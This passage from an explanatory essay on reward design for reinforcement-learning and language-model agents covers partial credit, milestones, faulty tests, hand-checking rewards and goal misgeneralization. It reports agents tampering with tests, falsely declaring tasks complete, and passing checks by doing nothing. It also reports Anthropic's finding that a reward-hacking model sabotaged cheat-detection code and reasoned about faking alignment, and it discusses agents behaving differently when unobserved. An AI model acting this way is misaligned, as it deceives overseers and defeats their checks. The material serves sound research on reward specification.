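When Yang and colleagues rescored the same 4,352 attempts with the new formula, failed attempts' share of the reward fell to 28.72%, and no failed attempt scored 1 or more.

Ranking every success above every failure still doesn't make the agent maximise its chance of success, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a cautious repair always passes 30 checks and earns 0.60, but never completes the task. A thorough rewrite either completes the task and passes 30 checks, earning 1.60, or breaks everything and earns 0. The two options have equal expected reward when the rewrite's chance of success is 0.60 ÷ 1.60 = 0.375, so an agent with a 30% chance of completing the task would maximise its expected reward by choosing the repair. Multiplying the partial credit by 0.1 would lower this threshold to about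 0.06.

The rescoring shows how the formula distributes reward but doesn't test what a model learns from it. In the last phase of training, one branch used the new reward and another kept the old one. The branch with the new reward scored higher on three of four benchmarks and 0.19 percentage points lower on the fourth. But two more training steps lowered its scores on three benchmarks by 2.4 to 3 points, so the comparison depends on when training stopped. Yang and colleagues say that matched training runs are still necessary. *T1* (2026) trained terminal agents with both binary and more detailed rewards, but on different tasks and from different starting models, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward either.

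A rising partial score may also be a poor measure of how many tasks an agent completes. On a benchmark of 46 long tasks, imitation training raised the model's average partial score from 0.21 to 0.29, but the model still completed none. The final model scored 0.37 and completed five.

### Credit for single turns and milestones

Developers can also use partial progress by rewarding the turns that produced it. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises rewarding steps at the finest level where the feedback is trustworthy. For many agents, though, the feedback covers only a few of the steps that matter.

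Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it changes the database. A successful attempt needs five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of attempts all measurable progress came from the last call, because looking something up doesn't change the database.

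The researchers updated several copies of a model once each, using the same attempts but different rewards for each copy. They then scored the copies on how well they met the required conditions in new tasks.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| 1 or 0 for the outcome | 0.484 |
| Share of database fields correct, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| The same with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.560 |
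| Credit moved to the turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Credit moved to random turns | 0.513 |

Partial credit helped when every turn shared it, and three levels of credit worked about as well as a continuous score. Moving the credit to the turn that changed the database was no better than moving it to a random turn. In both cases, most of the necessary calls received no credit.

The result for the binary reward is less certain. The reward made the model worse than no training in four of five runs, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time if harm and benefit were equally likely. A single update also can't show what a full training run would do. The evidence against concentrated credit is stronger, since a model from another family also did worse with it, by an average of 0.048 over 32 runs, and did worse again in a separate set of 20. In an artificial task, concentrated credit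 did better only when the check could verify more than about 80% of the necessary steps.

Milestones are larger units, such as picking up the right object or opening the right product page. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared milestone rewards with a sparse reward for correct formatting and top-level performance. An 8B model won medals in 5 of 22 machine-learning competitions (22.7%) with milestone rewards and 3 (13.6%) with the sparse reward. A 14B model won medals in 5 (22.7%) and 4 (18.2%), respectively. The differences are therefore only two competitions for the 8B model and one for the 14B model.

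As with keys and doors, a fixed reward for each milestone can lead the agent to collect milestones instead of finishing the task. Zhou and Li instead use a program that learns from past attempts how strongly each milestone predicts later progress. The program combines this with the success rate from similar situations and a deduction for going in circles to compute a potential. Each turn is credited according to how it changes the potential, as in potential-based shaping. The program uses this credit only where comparing attempts gives no signal, and reduces it as the agent's success rate rises.

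With a 1.5B-parameter model, the method scored 4.4 percentage points higher on simulated household tasks and 5.3 points higher in the online shop than a method that scores turns by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. With a 7B model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.7 points. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply here, because the shaping rewards no longer cancel over an episode when the program applies them to only some turns and rescales them within each group.

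### Success by the wrong route

An agent can pass a check on the outcome without reaching it in the intended way. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) distinguishes accidental from purposeful success. In its example, an agent in a maze it can't see receives the instructions "Right, Up, Up, Right" and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Other sequences of moves also reach the goal, so the agent can earn the full reward without following the instructions. An agent that learns to do this will probably fail when it gets new instructions.

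The same thing happens when a model writes a small program to answer a question about a table, such as which nation won the most silver medals. A program that returns the first row is right whenever the winner is listed first. Over many tables, a program that compares the medal counts earns more reward, but training can favor it only if the model sometimes writes it. Until then, training reinforces only the accidental successes.

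Agarwal and Norouzi added a second reward that scores features of each attempt. They tuned it to maximize the trained agent's performance on held-out questions, where methods that reach correct answers by accident tend to fail. This improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two sets of questions about tables.

Current agents also get right results by wrong methods. One of Yang and colleagues' test tasks asked for a program that evaluates expressions using components written in Rust and C. In one attempt, the final model built the components, but its program used the C component only to check that it was connected and did the calculations in Python. The output was right, so the attempt passed every test. To reject it, the designer would have to test how the program works as well as what it prints.

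Agents also declare unfinished tasks complete. In 748 of the 3,104 failed attempts in the audit, the agent declared the task complete within the first ten turns, though some of those agents then kept working. The old reward gave these attempts 0.47 on average, compared with 0.41 for failed attempts overall. The new reward gave them 0.22. A declaration should end the episode or trigger the check, but it shouldn't count as evidence of success.

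Doing nothing can also pass a check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 checklist for benchmark designers by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, describes airline customer-service tasks in which an agent that took no action scored 38%. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct final database is unchanged. If developers used this check as a reward, an agent that couldn't tell which requests were forbidden would score higher by doing nothing until it could succeed on more than 38% of tasks by acting. Developers can find this problem with very little effort by running an idle agent before training.

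### Faulty tests and cheating

Tests can be too weak or too strict. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that in 10.9% the agent's starting files revealed the answer. The same model then repaired the tasks. Its judgments would have to be compared with human reviews to establish their accuracy, but even a much lower rate would mean that many training tasks reward wrong solutions.

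Overly strict tests reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in a separate audit the same year.

An overly strict test mostly lowers everyone's score in evaluation, but it can do more harm in training. If a test rejects every correct solution, all honest attempts fail and the model learns nothing from the group. If one attempt in eight instead passes by tampering with the test, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, and training on the task reinforces only cheating.

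The choice of how to score detected cheating can change a result enormously. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, and reporting only one would have hidden the gap between them.

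The same choice in training determines which behaviour the model learns. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two honest successes, two cases of cheating and four failures.

| How cheating counts | Honest success | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As success | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| As failure | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the group | 1.41 | – | −0.71 |

Leaving cheating attempts out of training avoids rewarding them but doesn't discourage them. Counting them as failures discourages them, but only when the developer detects the cheating, so training may favour cheating that is harder to notice.

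### What else a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined whether cheating on tests has effects beyond bad code. They described ways to cheat on programming tests to a pretrained model, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because their tests were open to such cheating.

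At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better aligned than it was, although training had rewarded neither this nor the sabotage.

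After ordinary safety training, which rewards the chat responses people prefer, the model behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating was effective, and so was safety training on a wider range of situations.

As a third remedy, the researchers left the tests and rewards unchanged but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour on the other evaluations fell by 75 to 90%. The permission probably helped because a model that cheats against its instructions also becomes more inclined to other misconduct that it associates with cheating. If so, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what its instructions say about the rewarded behaviour.

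The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks where it would work. They measured only what happens after a model has learned to cheat. A model that has permission to cheat also still fails to do the programming tasks properly. Permission can limit the damage from faults that the developer has missed, but a developer who knows that a test is faulty should repair it.

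## Testing the reward and the trained agent

Some of the faults in earlier sections were visible on paper, such as the seven driving rewards under which a crash earned more than staying parked. Others appeared only after training, and some only when a trained agent met a situation missing from its training. Paper checks take the least work, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Writing the whole specification

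A complete specification includes the reward function, the conditions that end an episode, the discount factor and the length of a time step. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one described all four thoroughly. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with such gaps tend to have worse rewards, but they didn't test this.

The step length changes how quickly rewards add up and how quickly discounting shrinks them, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a detail of the simulator. In the town task with a reward for speed, the car took ten steps a second and could make up for its collision penalty in a sixth of a second. At 20 steps a second, the same code would halve that time. With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward would also fall to 10% of its value in about 11.5 seconds instead of 22.9.

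Writing everything down also helps a designer notice what the reward leaves out or counts twice. A car that is rewarded for progress but not for comfort has no incentive to avoid harsh braking. If one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, a collision that dents the car's own door is penalized twice. Knox and colleagues treat both omissions and double counting as reasons to examine the reward more closely.

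For the key-and-door task, a specification might read:

- Goal: fetch the key, then open the door, then reach the exit, and be on the exit when time runs out.
- Environment: the door is closed but unlocked, the agent can drop the key, and the first room contains a pit.
- End of episode: after 100 steps, or at once if the agent falls into the pit. The limit is a real deadline, so the agent can see the clock.
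- Discounting: none.
- Required ranking: success above everything else, and a fall below everything else. The other failures can come in any order.

The last item records what the designer wants before choosing any numbers, so that the numbers can be checked against it. It isn't part of the reward.

### Scoring episodes by hand

The designer can now write out a few episodes and calculate the return of each. The table compares three candidate rewards, which all subtract 0.5 for a fall. The final-state reward gives 1 if the agent is on the exit at step 100. The second reward adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key or opens the door. The third, a reward machine, gives 1 when the agent first reaches the exit after fetching the key and opening the door, in that order.

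| Episode | Final state | Final state plus bonuses | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches key, opens door, reaches exit at step 40 and stays | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up key and stops | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Picks up and drops key 40 times | 0 | **4.0 (wrong)** | 0 |
| Succeeds at step 40, then leaves the exit | 0 | 0.2 | **1 (wrong)** |
| Opens door without key, reaches exit at step 25 and stays | **1 (wrong)** | 1.1 | 0 |
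| Falls into pit at step 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each reward gets one comparison wrong. The final-state reward gives the same score to a proper success and a walk through the unlocked door. With the bonuses, the proper success happens to score 0.1 higher, but playing with the key scores more than three times as much as finishing. The reward machine tracks the order of events correctly but gives the reward too early, so an agent that then leaves the exit keeps it. If the machine instead gives the reward at step 100, and only if the agent is still on the exit, it gets every comparison right.

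The required ranking implies 11 comparisons between episodes, six involving success and five more involving the fall. The reward with bonuses gets ten of them right, but an agent looks for the highest return and will find it in the one comparison the reward gets wrong. An average rate of agreement is therefore a poor pass mark, including for automated versions of the test. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well the preferences implied by a reward function between sets of episodes match a person's, and warns that the metric may mislead if the person's stated preferences aren't their real ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a method called CARD, which keeps episodes from earlier training and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures.

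The designer has to score the table again after every change, even a small one. Suppose the corrected machine works but the agent is slow, so the designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward at each step. An episode that lasts 100 steps loses 1, while one that ends with a fall at step 8 loses only 0.08. Doing nothing now returns −1 and falling into the pit returns −0.58, so an agent that can't yet find the exit gets a higher return by jumping into the pit. The penalty for the fall would have to exceed 0.92 to make falling worse than doing nothing again.

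Discounting keeps the ranking of outcomes but changes the gaps between their values. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 is worth 0.37 and a fall at step 8 is worth −0.46, so the probability of success at which trying is as good as doing nothing rises from 1/3 to about 0.56.

### Looking for loopholes with a small agent

A table covers only the episodes that somebody thought of. Suppose the designer fixes the second reward by rewarding only the first key pick-up. The new reward ranks every episode in the table correctly, but an agent can get 4.0 by opening and closing the door 40 times, an episode the table doesn't include.

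On a small grid, the designer can check for such loopholes by computing the best policy exactly. The sweeps that pass value backwards from the exit also work for a reward with bonuses, provided that the state includes everything the reward depends on. If the best policy spends the episode at the door, the reward has a loophole. When a task is too large for this method, designers usually train a small agent for a short time instead, though this finds only the loopholes that the agent happens to learn.

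Either way, it helps to record two returns. The true return counts only what the designer wants, here the corrected machine's reward. The shaped return includes the bonuses. If the shaped return climbs to 4 while the true return stays at 0, the agent has found a loophole that would look like success in a single combined figure.

The driving papers rarely made this separation. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, rather than its results, and that two more arguably did. The cars earned reward for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes or steering straight. Each of these can be wrong in some cases. For example, a driver should change lanes to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight described which part of the reward was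 the goal and which was guidance, and only three reported returns. Just one discussed the harm, noting that its racing car didn't take the best line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether the reward encourages an agent's odd behaviour. The designer edits the episode just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then scores both versions. For the agent at the door, the edited version shows it opening the door once and walking to the exit. This version earns a return of 1.1, compared with 4.0 for the original, so the reward is at fault. If the edited version had scored higher, the designer would have to consider other causes, such as incomplete training or what the agent has learned to pursue.

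They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They think the researchers had probably noticed any such behaviour during development and adjusted the reward until it stopped.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the ten driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the result.

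Designing a reward by trial and error removes obvious faults, but it also fits the reward to the test conditions. Designers usually try out rewards with one learning algorithm and short training runs, then train for longer with the reward they choose. If they later compare algorithms, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, and when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

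Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how badly a reward can overfit to one set of conditions. In their grid world, food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

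They trained agents by Q-learning with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real goal. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 to 0.12 when they changed the discount factor (γ) and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. With one function, agents were free of hunger for about 24% of all training steps at γ = 0.8 and 3% at γ = 0.99.

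These correlations probably exaggerate the problem for working designers. Most of the 5,196 functions came from combining preset values, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a function, regardless of how fast an agent learns it. A second comparison partly addresses this objection by using 107 functions that people had written and that led to the right policy in at least the easier layouts. Of the six pairs of four learning algorithms, only one showed a correlation above 0.2. But with so few functions, most of the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a weak relation from none.

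The reward functions came from a study of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions gave the most reward to the right policy, but only 47% did so in every layout.

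One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. This ranking of situations seems sensible, but if food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Even on a lucky trip to the food, the agent earns about 2.7 on the way out, 10 from the ten steps it can eat on average before getting thirsty, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Scoring two or three whole episodes by hand would have exposed the error.

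Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted, meaning that a reward the participant had tried and dropped did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose, because participants tried about four rewards each, which gives roughly nine chances to find a better one, and the required difference was only 2% of the training steps. The finding that over half of the final rewards described the wrong task is more solid, because they calculated the best policy for each reward by repeated sweeps.

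Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error. The model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. A program trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to revise the best reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a method called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button. All eight passed the checks for working code, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

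The paper compared six such methods on four collections of simulated robot tasks, then tested 30 variations of them. Only four variations clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the version of the policy that had scored highest on its own reward. More trial and error raises scores, but two of the paper's authors also watched recordings of the policies and found that high-scoring ones often behaved in ways nobody would want. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored at least 75% on the benchmark's main reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Knox and colleagues would call this a missing attribute in the reward.

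For humanoid robots learning to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75%, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To see whether training or the reward was responsible, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as those nine. This is the same test as in the table of hand-written episodes, and the researchers could have run it before any training.

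The two raters were judging their own project, and they agreed much less about what looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task. Still, few people would need a larger study to object to the force on the arm. The ratings also show where watching isn't enough. People's judgments of whether a robot had succeeded had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on tabletop tasks, 0.36 on tasks of assisting a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success depends on speeds and forces that are hard to see on video. (The methods for validating a success check apply to these judgments too.)

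### Testing where the stages come apart

A reward can pass every test described so far and still produce an agent that pursues a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze of keys and chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened but not for collecting keys, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that tried to collect every key did well.

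The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it ignored the remaining chests and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

This behavior resembles that of the agent that picks up and drops the key 40 times, but that agent's designer had rewarded it for picking up keys. Here the reward didn't include keys, and it was correct in both kinds of maze. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because they were easier to get than opened chests and were associated with reward throughout training. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

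An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on its training reward in the new situation. Measuring the true return therefore distinguishes the two problems, but a designer who measures it only in the training mazes will never see the second.

The obvious remedy is to include mazes where the two goals conflict. In another game, an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, though later work suggests that such a small share is not always enough.

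Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. They varied the share of training mazes that resembled the test. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the agent still collected too many keys unless about 10% or more of those mazes had more keys than chests. The threshold was also about 10% in a task where a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in one corner of a maze, and it was 1% in a third task.

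They explain this with a bound. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in one training maze in 100. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely gets closer to the optimum than that, so it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

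Their remedy is to train the agent more on mazes where its estimated regret is high. Regret is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the chests has high regret exactly where chests are scarce and keys are plentiful, so it sees those mazes more often. When given the exact best return for each maze, the strongest version prevented the failure in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, the smallest being one maze in 100,000.

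The best possible return is seldom known exactly, however. When the program instead used the highest return the agent had reached in a maze, the method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. In a maze with few chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the program underestimated the best possible return and calculated little regret. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, which a designer is least likely to have checked.

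Testing an agent on episodes of a different length can also show which goal it has learned. In a grid world from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 when a monster catches it and can pick up shields for protection. Shields matter most early in an episode, while monsters remain. In long episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

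For the key-and-door agent, a few changed grids would test the most likely confusions:

| Change | An agent that learned the task | An agent that learned something else |
|---|---|---|
| Three keys in the first room | Takes one and leaves | Collects all three |
| Exit moved out of its usual corner | Goes to the exit | Goes to the empty corner |
| Second door that leads to a dead end | Ignores it | Opens both |
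| Time limit of 300 steps instead of 100 | Finishes and stays | Finishes, then leaves after step 100 |

An agent's value estimates can't replace such tests, because they may not reflect the goal it acts on. Langosco and colleagues tried to read the agent's goal from its value estimates in the coin game. The value network's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The value network and the network that chose actions had learned different wrong goals.

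### Whether agents pursue reward itself

Byrnes makes the same division in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Specification gaming happens when the reward function rewards something the designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralization happens because an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its learned value estimates and receives the reward only after it has acted. The estimates match the reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones. When they differ, the reward corrects the estimates for next time, which is soon enough for most mistakes but not for irreversible ones, such as an agent editing its own reward function.

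His example is people, whose brains he thinks run a similar algorithm. Someone who doesn't want to become an addict may refuse an addictive drug even though it would feel very good. They act on their own valuation of taking the drug rather than on the reward it would produce.

Alex Turner takes this further in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward works as reinforcement, which "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and he questions the common expectation that a very capable agent will want reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever in its network led it to notice rubbish, approach it and put it away. The robot may come to care about rubbish or tidy floors, but there is no particular reason for it to care about the number that the training program computed. On this view, a designer who sets the reward for an exit to 1 is choosing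 what to strengthen, and shouldn't assume the agent will value exits at 1. The key-collecting agent fits this view well.

The essay drew objections. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The sweeps over a four-by-four grid are a clear example. The program calculates its actions from the reward on every run, so if someone moves the reward to another square and reruns it, it goes to the new square. A trained network that picks actions without such a calculation would keep going to the old square. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of system future agents will resemble.

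Another objection is that agents might learn to seek reward even if the algorithm doesn't require it. A language model can describe what training is and reason about what a test will accept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking models plausible and reports early signs of motives like these. It adds that training could favour several similar motives, of which wanting a high reward in the current episode is only one, and that their risks differ.

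Turner argues in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that cheating on software tests does not establish that models pursue reward. A model may edit a test to make it pass because training reinforced that kind of shortcut, without any thought of reward. He classes the observed behavior as specification gaming and says that no experiments had yet measured whether models choose actions because those actions bring reward.

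Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since worked on such a measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They give models contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. Like moving the coin, this is meant to separate the possible reasons for the same behaviour. A model that acts for the sake of reward should change its behaviour when its belief changes, while one that cares about the task or has a fixed habit should behave much the same.

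The answer affects how much we can learn from the changed grids. They can expose an agent that has come to value keys, because it will show this wherever keys are plentiful. An agent that sought reward could pass every grid it took to be part of training, then behave differently when it believed nobody was scoring it.

The length of training can also affect what an agent comes to want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers limiting the updates that reward makes to an agent's desires. If the reward has a loophole, stopping the updates early can keep the agent from learning to want it. But the agent then keeps the desires it has at that point, which in a maze may include a desire for keys, and its behaviour in new situations depends on the order in which it learned things. Further training on varied mazes would correct the desire for keys, but would also give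 the agent more time to find a loophole, such as the door that gives a reward of 0.1 every time it opens.
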